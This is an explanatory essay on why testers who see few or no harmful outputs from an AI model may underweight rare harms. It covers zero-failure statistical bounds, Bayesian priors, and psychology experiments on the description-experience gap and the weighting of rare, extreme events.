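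This is an example of what chance would produce, not an experiment. It shows that most of a team could sincerely believe a model never fails when their only error of judgment is trusting a small sample.

### What a clean record rules out

When a test finds no failures, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. One way to bound it is to ask how high the true rate could be if a clean result still had a 5% chance of happening:

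(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. If a model gives 100 answers and none are harmful, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 3%. With 1,000 answers, the bound is about 0.3%. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data, not the most likely one.

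The rule holds only if the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. Broadwater warns that repeated answers may be correlated, for instance because of conditions on the company's servers. Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, too, so a model that handles one will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size. By this rough correction, 1,000 clean answers would be worth about 290, and the upper bound would rise from 0.3% to about 1%.

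Testers also need to be clear about what they are counting. Kaur cites the published report on Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky but not how often a user would receive a harmful response. Kaur also counts a hundred red-teaming prompts as one trial if the red-teamer adapts each prompt to the last response.

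Even a valid bound applies only to the inputs in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may represent deliberate attacks better. The bound also depends on what share of the harmful answers the judge catches. If the judge catches only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

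### Seeing nothing and expecting something

People who see no failures do not have to conclude that there are none. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine a clean result with what someone believed beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* trials without a failure, the expected rate is

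1 / (n + 2)

After 100 clean answers, the estimated failure rate is 1/102, or about 1%. For the 41 testers who saw no failures in 20 answers, it is 1/22, or 4.5%, which is more than four times the model's true rate. People underweight a rare event if they treat its frequency in their sample as the true rate, or if they don't know that the event is possible. A small sample alone does not make them underweight it.

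A student in the sampling paradigm who draws seven zeros has no reason to suspect that the button can also produce 32. An evaluator testing for a particular harm knows it could happen and can allow for it, although this doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of. The formula doesn't describe how evaluators behave, so it can't show whether they make this allowance.

A flat prior is also a strange starting point for a rare event, because it assumes a 50% chance that the model fails more than half the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance given before some scans. The older agent had caused such reactions in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. The expected rate for the new agent is 0.59% with a flat prior and 0.022%, about 27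 times lower, with a prior based on the older agent. Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should use what they already know instead of choosing a deliberately cautious prior. For a new AI model, its predecessor's record could serve the same purpose if the two are similar enough.

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model fails once in 100 answers or once in 200. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same clean result lowers it only to 44%, while a single failure among the 520 answers would raise it to 61%. In a test of this size, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean record when the higher rate is below about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence when it is above that. An evaluator is therefore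 right to give a clean result little weight if the harm is very rare, but not if it is fairly common.

### From a test to ten million uses

The number of failures to expect after release is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten million uses would produce about 1,000 harmful answers:

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000

This average holds even if failures are not independent. If they cluster, they will affect fewer kinds of request, but the expected total is the same as long as the rate is right.

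A team that read 1,000 answers before release would have a 90.5% chance of seeing none of these failures. If it read 10,000 and found none, the upper bound on the failure rate, by the rule of three, would be 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 harmful answers in ten million uses. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 harmful answers, the team would need to read about 30,000 answers without finding a failure, unless it used statistical methods that can estimate rates too low to observe directly.

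## What else causes the gap once sampling error is removed?

Many people who sample never see the rare event, so sampling error must explain some of the gap. Psychologists disagree about whether it explains the whole gap. In 2006 Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that it does, after reanalysing the 2004 experiment using the frequencies the students had seen instead of the true probabilities. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014) reports that the choices then fitted prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities. On this account, people who sample weigh risks as readers do but have worse information.

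If Fox and Hadar are right, an evaluator who reads enough of a model's answers should weigh a rare harm the same way as a manager who reads its rate. Other researchers think that people also treat information differently when they have experienced it, in which case part of the gap could remain however many answers the evaluator reads.

### Giving both groups the same information

Researchers have tested this by giving samplers and readers information as similar as possible. Wulff and colleagues list 11 such comparisons. The gap ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 percentage points, with a weighted mean of 14.8.

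| Method | Gap (points) | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher payoffs, so that people draw more | 13.0 | Some sampling error remains |
| A large, fixed number of draws | 14.8, 14.8 and 19.8 | People can't stop when they want to |
| Large samples drawn without replacement | 18.7 and 22.7 | Each draw changes the odds of the next |
| An algorithm that steers samples towards the true probabilities | 4.1 and 26.1 | Draws are no longer independent |
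| Readers receive the frequencies that samplers saw (yoking) | 4.8 and 10.0 | Some choices become trivial |
| Only choices that followed a representative sample | 3.5 | Fewer choices to analyse |

These numbers are hard to interpret because yoking can make the gap look too small. In yoking, each reader receives the frequencies that one sampler saw, written as probabilities. If a sampler is choosing between 3 for certain and a 10% chance of winning 32, and draws seven zeros from the risky option, the paired reader has to choose between 3 for certain and 0 for certain. Both will take the 3, so the comparison will show no gap even if they would have weighed a rare event differently.

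When outcomes are drawn without replacement until none are left, every participant sees the exact proportions, but a rare outcome that occurs only once can't appear again after it has been drawn. Participants who notice this may start to look for patterns instead of judging how often each outcome occurs.

The highest and lowest figures both come from one experiment by Camilleri and Newell. The gap was 26.1 points with the steered samples but 3.5 points in the choices where participants had seen matching frequencies, so citing a single figure from this literature can mislead readers.

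By a rough comparison, equalising the information removes about a quarter of the gap. The mean gap is 14.8 points when experimenters fix the number of draws, compared with about 20 points in ordinary choices that include a safe option. I use that baseline because 84% of the fixed-draw choices included a safe option. The overall ordinary gap of 9.7 points is a less suitable baseline because it covers a different mix of choices.

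Wulff and colleagues avoided the side effects by searching their pooled data for people who happened to draw representative samples. They kept a choice if the frequency of the nonzero outcome was within 10% of its true probability. For a 10% chance of winning 32, the 32 had to make up between 9% and 11% of the draws. Only 3,681 of 41,223 choices qualified. Six problems had at least 40 such choices each, and the gap appeared in five of them.

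This is good evidence that sampling error is not the only cause, but the matching was loose for some problems, so it did not remove all of the sampling error. With an 80% chance of winning 4, the rule accepts any sample in which the 4 came up 72% to 88% of the time. The rare event, winning nothing, could therefore have made up as little as 12% of the draws instead of 20%.

### Do the latest outcomes count more?

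Hertwig and colleagues suggested in 2004 that recency contributes to the gap. If people mostly go by their last few draws, they are in effect using an even smaller sample. An event with a 10% chance on each draw will be absent from the last five draws 59% of the time.

Of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 10 found that later outcomes counted more (recency), two found that earlier outcomes counted more, and nine found no effect of order. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who decided when to stop sampling. Recency appeared in seven of the nine studies in which participants chose when to stop, but in only three of the eight in which the experimenter set the number of draws.

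The raw data showed the same pattern. Wulff and colleagues split each participant's draws into an earlier and a later half and checked which half better predicted the choice. The later half correctly predicted about 5 percentage points more choices when participants had decided when to stop, but the two halves predicted choices equally well when the experimenter had decided.

Fading memory is an unlikely explanation, because experimenters usually required longer samples than people chose for themselves, and longer samples should have produced more recency. People may instead stop when they see an outcome that decides their choice. Someone who draws a 32, stops at once and chooses that button will seem to have given the last draw extra weight. Alternatively, people who can stop at any time may keep a running score that favours later draws. Wulff and colleagues could not tell which explanation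 was right.

Either way, recency can't explain much of the gap that remains when information is equal. The gap was still 14.8 to 19.8 points in the three comparisons that fixed a large number of draws, where recency is usually absent. Wulff and colleagues also point out that stopping after a particular outcome doesn't by itself make people underweight rare events.

### Relying on a few remembered cases

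A person who has seen hundreds of outcomes may still base a choice on the few that come to mind, which has the same effect as drawing a small sample. For example, someone who saw the rare event in 10% of 500 draws but recalls only five draws at random has a 59% chance of not recalling the event at all.

The main evidence comes from the feedback paradigm. In 2010 Erev and colleagues reported two competitions in which researchers tried to predict people's choices. According to de Palma and colleagues, the winning models in both assumed that people rely on a small set of past experiences. A different mental process could lead to the same choices, so accurate prediction does not prove that people think this way. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, acknowledge that comparisons of explanations for underweighting in repeated choice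 have led to contradictory conclusions.

People can also lose information through the way they compare options. Hills and Hertwig found in 2010 that participants who switched often between the two buttons tended to choose the one that had won most rounds, whatever the size of the wins. In ten rounds of a sure 3 against a 10% chance of 32, the sure option will typically win nine. These participants showed a large gap, whereas de Palma and colleagues say that participants who seldom switched made choices more like those of readers. Participants chose how to search, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

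People estimate fairly accurately how often a rare event appeared, but they could still choose by thinking of a few cases. Testing this explanation would require measuring what people think about as they choose, which frequency estimates don't do.

### Probability weights after experience

Another possible cause is that people who see and remember the rare event correctly still weight its probability differently than they would if it were described to them. Wulff and colleagues list 32 analyses that tried to estimate these weights. Fourteen found that people who sampled overweighted rare events, and 12 found that they underweighted them. Three found overweighting that was weaker than with descriptions, one found nearly accurate weights, and two were inconclusive. Two research teams analysed the same data with different models and reached opposite conclusions.

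Averaging across people can also create the appearance of underweighting. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, Aydogan and Gao (2020) give the example of people who each draw five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize. Suppose half never see the prize and half see it once, so the frequencies they see are 0% and 20%, which average to the correct 10%. Suppose also that everyone overweights small probabilities, giving a 10% chance a weight of 0.15 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.24. The group's average weight is then (0 + 0.24)/2 = 0.12, which is below the 0.15 given by people who read the stated probability, even though everyone weighs what they saw in the same way.

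To avoid this problem, Aydogan and Gao made sure all samplers saw the exact probabilities. They recruited 89 students at Erasmus University and represented each gamble as an urn of 20 balls. One group read what the urn contained, while the other drew every ball, one at a time without replacement, and could take notes.

The researchers first measured how much each student valued different amounts of money. Each student then chose between a gamble and a sure amount that they would have valued equally if they weighted the probabilities accurately. A student who chose the gamble was therefore overweighting the chance of the better prize, and one who chose the sure amount was underweighting it. This method measures probability weighting more directly than most, because it does not assume that everyone values money in the same way.

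Samplers overweighted rare outcomes less than readers did, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031). But the usual pattern of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones was still more common than its opposite in both groups. It appeared in 51% of readers and 42% of samplers, while the opposite appeared in 9% of readers and 23% of samplers. For an outcome with a probability of 0.05, the lowest in the experiment, there was almost no evidence that samplers either overweighted or underweighted it. At 0.10, there was some evidence of underweighting, but Aydogan and Gao did not find it convincing. Experience seems to have made the weights more accurate, but not clearly lower than the true probabilities.

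People who sample may not use probability weights. They could average the outcomes from each button and choose the button with the higher average. Wulff and colleagues found that samplers who had seen every possible outcome chose the option with the higher average 66% of the time, whereas readers chose the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time. If people choose by averaging, an estimated weight summarises their choices without describing how they made them.

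### Ambiguity and the way the odds appear

Readers know the probabilities, but samplers can only estimate them and may not know which outcomes are possible. Economists call this ambiguity. A button that has paid 3 every time might later pay something else, and a sampler may suspect this after seeing two different outcomes from the other button.

De Palma and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who learned from samples underweighted rare events less when they knew all the possible outcomes. This suggests that not knowing what could happen contributes to the gap. Evidence about unknown probabilities is less consistent. Aydogan and Gao cite several studies in which people who sampled were more pessimistic than people who read descriptions of the options, and overweighted small probabilities less. They also cite two studies in which people who sampled overweighted small probabilities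 more.

Dislike of ambiguity also poorly explains why people underweight a rare harm. People who dislike ambiguity tend to be pessimistic about unknown odds, giving less weight to good outcomes and more to bad ones. This could make samplers turn down a small chance of a prize, but it should make them more cautious about a small chance of a loss. Likewise, an evaluator who dislikes not knowing a model's failure rate should be less willing to approve the model.

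The way odds are presented may affect choices even when people know the exact odds. In a 2013 study that de Palma and colleagues describe, Fox and colleagues offered people $150 if a 12-sided die landed on 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise. When the offer was worded this way, people chose as prospect theory predicts. When a table listed the prize for each of the 12 numbers, the pattern reversed and resembled decisions from experience, although nobody had sampled anything. One explanation is that a table with ten rows of $0 draws more attention to the chance of winning nothing.

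In the opposite change, participants sampled coloured cards and learned only afterwards what each colour paid, and they chose more like people who read probabilities. These results suggest that part of the gap comes from whether people see each case separately or think about an outcome's overall probability. A file of 100 model answers shows each case separately, whereas a failure rate combines them into one number.

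In *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked whether people remember odds in a different form when they learn them by sampling rather than by reading. In their first experiment, 60 students either read the odds or drew samples that matched them exactly, and then estimated the chance of winning. Those who had sampled were more accurate when they answered with a frequency, such as 2 in 10, than with a percentage. Those who had read the odds were almost perfect in both forms. These results show how people store the odds, but not whether the form changes their choices.

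### Testing four causes together

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer tested four of these causes in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (2022), using one experiment with 198 people at the University of Nottingham. Each gamble was a virtual deck of 40 cards in two colours. Participants knew what each colour paid and chose between drawing a card and taking a sure amount of money. One group read the percentage of each colour, and four groups learned about the deck by turning over cards. The team could test each cause separately by comparing groups that differed in only one respect.

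| Possible cause | Groups compared | Clear effect on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the odds | Reading percentages, or seeing all 40 cards with a record on screen | No |
| Memory | Seeing all 40 cards with the record, or without it | No |
| Ambiguity | Knowing that the 40 cards were the whole deck, or not knowing | No |
| Sampling error | Seeing all 40 cards, or only 18 | Yes, if the rare colour appeared too seldom |

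The rare colour made up 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the deck. When it was one card out of 40, a sample of 18 would miss it 55% of the time. Across all the groups that turned over cards, the gap was 9.35 percentage points, very close to the average in the meta-analysis. Drawing too few cards of the rare colour was the only cause that had a statistically significant effect on its own.

The other causes may still have an effect. Changes in format, memory and ambiguity each moved choices in the expected direction. The gap between readers and people who saw the whole deck without a record was slightly larger than the average in the literature but not statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed real effects of several points.

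Cubitt and colleagues also estimated probability weights and found that people who saw the whole deck tended to overweight rare events, with or without a record. But people without a record gave good outcomes with a probability of 2.5% clearly less weight than readers did. The format of the odds also differed between these two groups, so memory may not be the only reason. Removing the record alone made a significant difference at one of the nine probabilities tested, which could easily happen by chance. Cubitt and colleagues concluded that sampling error is the most important single cause and that other factors probably contribute, especially in combination.

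### Reading a record of someone else's sample

Most of these experiments compare people who draw a sample with people who read a probability. Many real decisions fall between the two. Someone who reads "0 of 100 outputs were harmful" in a safety report gets a description of a sample, without seeing the outputs or learning the true rate.

In *Sample decisions with description and experience*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) separated these differences by adding a third group. Suppose a sampler presses a button ten times and sees 32 once. A second person reads the record of these draws, knowing it comes from earlier plays. A third person reads that the probability of 32 is 10%. All three have the same numbers, so any difference between the first two must come from experiencing the draws, and any difference between the last two from having to infer a probability from a sample.

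Klingebiel and Zhu ran the experiment with 214 students at a European university and repeated it with 299 online workers in the United States. Everyone knew the possible outcomes, and samplers could see a record of their draws on screen. The analysis focused on five well-known problems, each with a safe option and a risky one.

Choices consistent with underweighting were most common among people who drew the samples and least common among those who read probabilities. Inferring the probability accounted for about a third of the gap, and experiencing the draws accounted for the rest. The table shows the estimated γ from the prospect-theory formula, where a value above 1 means people underweight small probabilities. The last column gives the weight each estimate implies for an outcome with a probability of 0.10.

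| What participants received | γ (95% interval) | Weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Described probabilities | 0.78 (0.63 to 1.13) | 0.15 |
| Described samples | 0.94 (0.75 to 1.34) | 0.11 |
| Experienced samples | 1.22 (0.97 to 1.64) | 0.06 |

The estimates are in the order Klingebiel and Zhu expected, but their intervals overlap and all include 1. The odds of a choice consistent with underweighting were 1.58 times as high for experienced samples as for described probabilities (interval 1.10 to 2.26). They were 1.36 times as high for experienced samples as for described samples (interval 0.96 to 1.95), so the effect of experience itself could be due to chance. Participants who drew samples also took part before the others, and only the later participants were randomly assigned, to one kind of description or the other. The one-third figure is therefore a rough estimate.

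The experiment offers a reason why inference matters, which Klingebiel and Zhu call statistical confidence. They give the example of a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one. The manager has seen five similar launches, of which one earned $12 million and four earned nothing. The old product is better on average if the true chance of success is below 2/12, or 16.7%. With a flat prior, the probability that the true rate is below this level is

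P(rate < 1/6, given 1 success in 5) = 0.26

A manager who knew the true rate was 20% would put this probability at zero. Keeping the old product looks like underweighting in both cases, but it is easier to defend when the manager has seen only five launches, because the true rate may be lower than the rate in the sample.

Both groups that received samples responded more strongly to statistical confidence than people who read probabilities did. When a sample strongly favoured one option, they chose it more consistently, so they more often chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Some of what researchers call underweighting may therefore be a sensible response to limited evidence. With different problems, having to infer the probability could shrink or reverse the gap.

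The experiment doesn't show how people read a clean safety record, such as "0 of 100 outputs were harmful". In the main analysis, Klingebiel and Zhu excluded choices in which the sampler had not seen both outcomes of the risky option, because someone who read the same frequencies as probabilities would have had no risk to consider. They also excluded samples of fewer than five draws.

Their reasoning still applies to it. With a flat prior, the probability that the true rate is above *r* after *n* answers without a failure is

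P(rate > r) = (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹

After 100 harmless answers, there is still a 36% chance that the model's failure rate is above 1 in 100 and a 90% chance that it is above 1 in 1,000. A reader who takes "0 of 100" to mean a 0% failure rate ignores this uncertainty. None of these experiments measured how often people do this.

### What a larger test set would change

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, testers who collect 30,000 answers should find about 30 harmful ones. About 95% of such tests would find between 19 and 41. Sampling error would no longer be a good reason to underweight this harm. Sampling error would still matter for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, which a test of this size would miss 74% of the time.

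Recency should matter little if testers fix the number of answers in advance, but it could matter more if they stop whenever they feel satisfied. A larger test would reduce ambiguity about the failure rate, but it would help less with harms that nobody has thought of, because testers may not recognise them or may never try the prompts that produce them.

Relying on a few remembered cases would still cause a gap without sampling error. If a tester read all 30,000 answers but judged the model by 20 that came to mind at random, there would be a 98% chance that none of the 20 was harmful, the same as if the tester had read only 20 answers. The real chance may be lower, because a harmful answer is probably easier to remember than an ordinary one.

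A larger test alone would not change the format of the result or any difference in how people weight experienced probabilities. But these effects may be small when people see very many outcomes. Klingebiel and Zhu cite an experiment by Jarvstad and colleagues in which people saw 300 outcomes and made choices that did not differ significantly from those based on stated probabilities.

In practice, hardly anyone would read 30,000 answers. An automated judge would label them, and the evaluator would read a description of the sample, such as "30 of 30,000". The order of the answers and the evaluator's memory of them would then no longer matter. The evaluator would still have to infer the true rate from the count, and the report's wording could still affect the decision.

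## When do people give rare bad events too much weight?

People who read the odds of a very rare bad event can give it too much weight. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between losing 5 for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options lose 5 on average, but Erev and Marx report in *Humans as intuitive classifiers* that 83% chose the certain loss. If this result carries over to AI, a manager who reads that a model gives a dangerous answer one time in 1,000 may be more cautious than the rate warrants.

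Seeing outcomes can reverse the effect, at least for good events. In a later experiment that Erev and Marx describe, people chose 25 times between a certain 2 and a gamble with a 1% chance of 101 and a 99% chance of 1. They took the gamble in 55% of the first five rounds, when they had only read the odds. Once they also saw the result of each choice, they took it 41% of the time, although they already knew the odds.

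These results fit the usual gap. But dangerous model outputs are striking as well as rare, and people tend to remember striking events. If people remember these outputs better than ordinary ones, they might overweight them even when they learn about a model from experience.

### Outcomes that are both rare and extreme

In the best-known gambles, the rare 32 was also the largest amount at stake, so the effects of rarity and extremity can't be separated. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, separated them in an experiment with 250 people at the University of Alberta. Participants clicked on pictures of doors to win or lose points, and after each choice they saw the outcomes of both doors. The choices used to measure their preferences were all between a door with a fixed outcome and a risky door with the same expected value.

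Mason and colleagues defined an extreme outcome as the best or worst in the session, which was a gain or loss of 40 points. These extreme outcomes were rare for one group of participants and common for the other, whose rare outcome was 0. The table shows how often people chose the risky door in the second half of the session.

| Fixed door | Risky door | Rare outcome | Chose the risky door |
|---|---|---|---|
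| Lose 4 | 10% chance of losing 40 | Bad and extreme | 79.1% |
| Win 36 | 90% chance of winning 40 | Bad but not extreme | 91.3% |
| Win 4 | 10% chance of winning 40 | Good and extreme | 24.4% |
| Lose 36 | 90% chance of losing 40 | Good but not extreme | 6.7% |

All four results are consistent with underweighting. People chose a gamble with a 10% chance of the session's worst loss about four times out of five, although the gamble was no better on average than the certain loss. The underweighting was weaker when the rare event was extreme, by 12.2 percentage points for bad events and 17.7 points for good ones. The two biases were additive, and rarity had a much larger effect than extremity.

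The 12.2-point difference may overstate how much extremity helps. It comes from comparing a choice about losses with a choice about gains, which people may treat differently anyway. The common outcome was also extreme in the second group, so any tendency to remember extremes would have made those participants neglect the rare outcome even more.

People do overweight extreme outcomes that are not rare. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) used one risky door that paid 40 or 80 points and another that paid 0 or 40. By the end of the session, each outcome had a 50% chance, and each risky door had a fixed alternative worth the same on average. Participants chose the risky door 18 to 25 percentage points more often when it could pay 80, the best outcome in the session, than when it could pay 0, the worst.

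What counts as extreme depends on the other outcomes people see. In another experiment with 390 people, Ludvig and colleagues added a door that could give both better and worse outcomes than any other door. It changed how people chose between the other doors only if they saw it early in the session. Similarly, a tester might find a moderately harmful output less remarkable after starting with very shocking outputs than after starting with harmless ones. This is a guess, because the experiment involved only points.

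### Why extreme outcomes come to mind

Mason and colleagues explain both biases by assuming that people choose based on a few remembered outcomes. Suppose someone recalls three random results from the door with a 10% chance of losing 40, and takes the risk if the average of those results is better than a sure loss of 4. The chance that none of the three is the large loss is 0.9³, so this person takes the risk 73% of the time. The figure is the same for the rare bad event that is not extreme, so small samples alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

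The researchers then made extreme outcomes 5% more likely to enter the sample. If this raises the chance of recalling the large loss from 10% to 15% on each draw, the person takes the risk 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. In the group where the extreme outcome is common, the chance of recalling the rare 0 falls to 5%, and the person takes the risk more often, 86% of the time. This change matches the direction of the effect better than its size, since participants in both groups took the risk more often than these figures.

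Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that a memory biased towards extremes is useful to someone with little time to think. Their example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. A person who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probabilities would have to imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of considering death at least once. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of considering it at all.

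Lieder and colleagues therefore propose that the probability *q* of recalling or imagining an outcome *o* depends on its extremity as well as its probability *p*:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

Here *u(o)* is the utility of the outcome and *ū* is the average utility of outcomes in similar situations. If a one-in-a-million disaster is a billion times as bad as the alternative is good, it comes to mind first almost every time. In the theory, people then partly correct for this by giving each extreme outcome they recall less weight in the final estimate, so an event can come to mind easily without dominating the decision.

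To test the theory, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people overestimated how common it was (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). The average estimate for murder was about 160 times the true figure, while the estimate for headaches was 4% too low.

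These results are only indirect evidence about choices from experience. Participants gave estimates rather than making choices, and they probably knew about murder from the news, not from their own lives. Murder is also much rarer than headaches, and people tend to overestimate rare events whether or not they are extreme.

### High estimates and risky choices

People can overestimate the probability of a rare event when asked about it and still underweight it when they choose. In 2009 Barron and Yechiam had people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20. They chose the gamble most of the time, but on average they estimated the chance of losing 20 at about 25%. At that probability the gamble would lose 5 on average, so the certain loss would be clearly better.

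Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, re-examined this paradox in three experiments with 412 participants at the University of New South Wales. Most participants made 120 choices with full feedback. After the first 40, they also estimated each round how likely the rare outcome was to appear in the next round. As a group, they again overestimated the rare event and preferred the gamble.

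In the second and third experiments, 77% of participants gave estimates that depended on how many rounds had passed since the last rare event. They seemed to think the random outcomes followed a pattern. Someone who tries to predict each round will usually expect the common outcome, and will take the gamble in those rounds. What looks like underweighting may therefore come from a mistaken belief that the outcomes are predictable.

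The same belief can also make the average estimate too high. Estimates that vary from round to round have more room to be wrong above 15% than below it. Psychologists call such estimates regressive, because errors pull them towards the middle of the scale. Erev and Marx point out that random answers alone would have this effect. Suppose someone knows that an event has a 15% chance but gives a random answer one time in five, and the random answers average 50%. Their mean estimate will be

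0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22%

For an event that happens once in 1,000 cases, the same error gives a mean estimate of about 10%, which is 100 times the true rate. High estimates of a very rare harm are therefore poor evidence that people worry about it too much.

Szollosi and colleagues concluded that people's beliefs and choices are consistent. For 83% of participants, a higher estimate made the gamble less likely to be their next choice, but this doesn't show that their beliefs justified their choices. In the original problem, anyone who wanted to lose as few points as possible should have preferred the certain loss if they thought the chance of losing 20 was above 15%. The paradox is smaller than it first seemed, but some inconsistency may remain.

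At the end of the second and third experiments, participants recalled seeing about 15 rare events on average, although they had seen 18. They overestimated only when they predicted the next round. Paying people for accurate predictions brought their estimates closer to 15%. But it also led participants who made choices as well as predictions to take the gamble more often, though this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two experiments. Correcting an overestimate could therefore make people less cautious.

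The two errors do not always occur together. In *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, Zhang and Dai (2023) asked people to judge how strongly two things, such as age and favourite cuisine, were related. People who sampled individual cases gave more moderate judgments than people who read a table of the same frequencies. Regressive estimates could explain this difference, but the data did not support the explanation that people both overestimated and underweighted the rare cases.

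Asking people about an event can make it seem more likely to them. Erev and Marx call this the mere-presentation effect. In a 1978 study, people estimated the probability that a fuel-system fault was why a car would not start. The average estimate was 15%, but it rose to 23% when the researchers listed possible fuel problems. A form that asks testers about a particular harm might raise their estimates in the same way.

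### What happens after people see a rare event

In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015), Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found in published data that people's sensitivity to a rare event first falls and then rises, peaking long after the event. This differs from the gradual decline in caution one might expect after a bad surprise.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, observed sensitivity to a rare loss fall and later rise in people who made 100 choices with full feedback. One option always paid 0, and the other had a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10. People were most likely to take the gamble exactly three rounds after it produced the loss, and then became more cautious. They report that sensitivity usually peaks about 12 to 15 rounds after the rare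 event.

People can be more sensitive to rare bad events without overweighting them. The gamble was slightly worse than the safe option on average, yet people took it in 71% of choices. After choosing it and losing 10, they chose it again 67% of the time. People who had chosen the safe option were more likely to switch to the gamble after seeing it lose 10 (58%) than after seeing it win 1 (48%). A surprise seems to make people change their choice, even when the outcome they just saw favors their original one.

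Erev and Marx suggest that the wave arises because people look for earlier situations that resemble the current one. Someone in round 64 might think back to rounds that followed the same three outcomes. If the last three outcomes were all wins, there are about 44 such rounds. If one of them was a loss, there are only about five, and there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five produced another loss. The person will then probably conclude that the gamble is safe. Erev and Marx offer this explanation to make sense of existing results, not as a theory that makes testable predictions.

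Other evidence supports a role for pattern-seeking. *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?* (Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu, 2023) found that the wave and the underweighting of rare events were both associated with people's ability to find real patterns. It found no credible link with intelligence or memory capacity. If this also holds for testers, more intelligent testers would be no less likely to underweight rare harmful outputs.

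In *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), Plonsky and Erev found that rare bad outcomes caused the wave only when people saw the results of both options. When people see only the result of the option they chose, those who avoid an option after a bad result stop learning about it, so their caution can last. Yang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), who analysed 3 million choices from 139 studies, note that earlier research found people more likely to repeat a choice after a good surprise in some cases and less likely in others.

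*Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rare outcomes can have extra influence on choices, but for bad outcomes it found this only in mice. In the human experiment, 17 people learned which of two buttons usually paid a reward after each of four sounds. Early in learning, they were more likely to repeat a choice after a rare reward than after a common one, although the rewards were identical. Rare failures to win had no such effect, perhaps because people lost nothing when they happened. Mice that were punished with a short timeout did react more strongly to rare punishments, especially when the chance of punishment was 10% or 5%.

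### A tester who has seen one alarming output, and one who has seen none

Suppose a tester reads 100 answers from a model and none are alarming. The tester has no striking output to remember, so the harm's extremity can't offset the effect of its rarity. The evidence therefore suggests that the tester will underweight the harm, unless they already know about it and allow for it. The same tester may still give a high estimate when asked how likely the harm is, because people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and the question itself draws attention to the harm. A team could therefore collect cautious estimates from people who would still recommend releasing the model.

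Whether a tester overweights or underweights a harm depends first on how rare it is compared with the size of the sample. Suppose one of the 100 answers is harmful. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the tester has seen the harm at ten times its true rate and will overweight it by taking the sample at face value. If the true rate is 1 in 50, the tester has seen only half the expected number and is more likely to underweight the harm.

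Memory could change this result in either direction. If the tester judges the model by recalling three of the 100 answers at random, the alarming one has only a 3% chance of being among them. It would have to be about 26 times as easy to recall as each ordinary answer to have an even chance. A dangerous answer might well be that memorable, but a loss of 40 points in a laboratory game probably is not. The experiments show that people give a rare event more weight when it is extreme, but not whether they would give a dangerous output too much weight.

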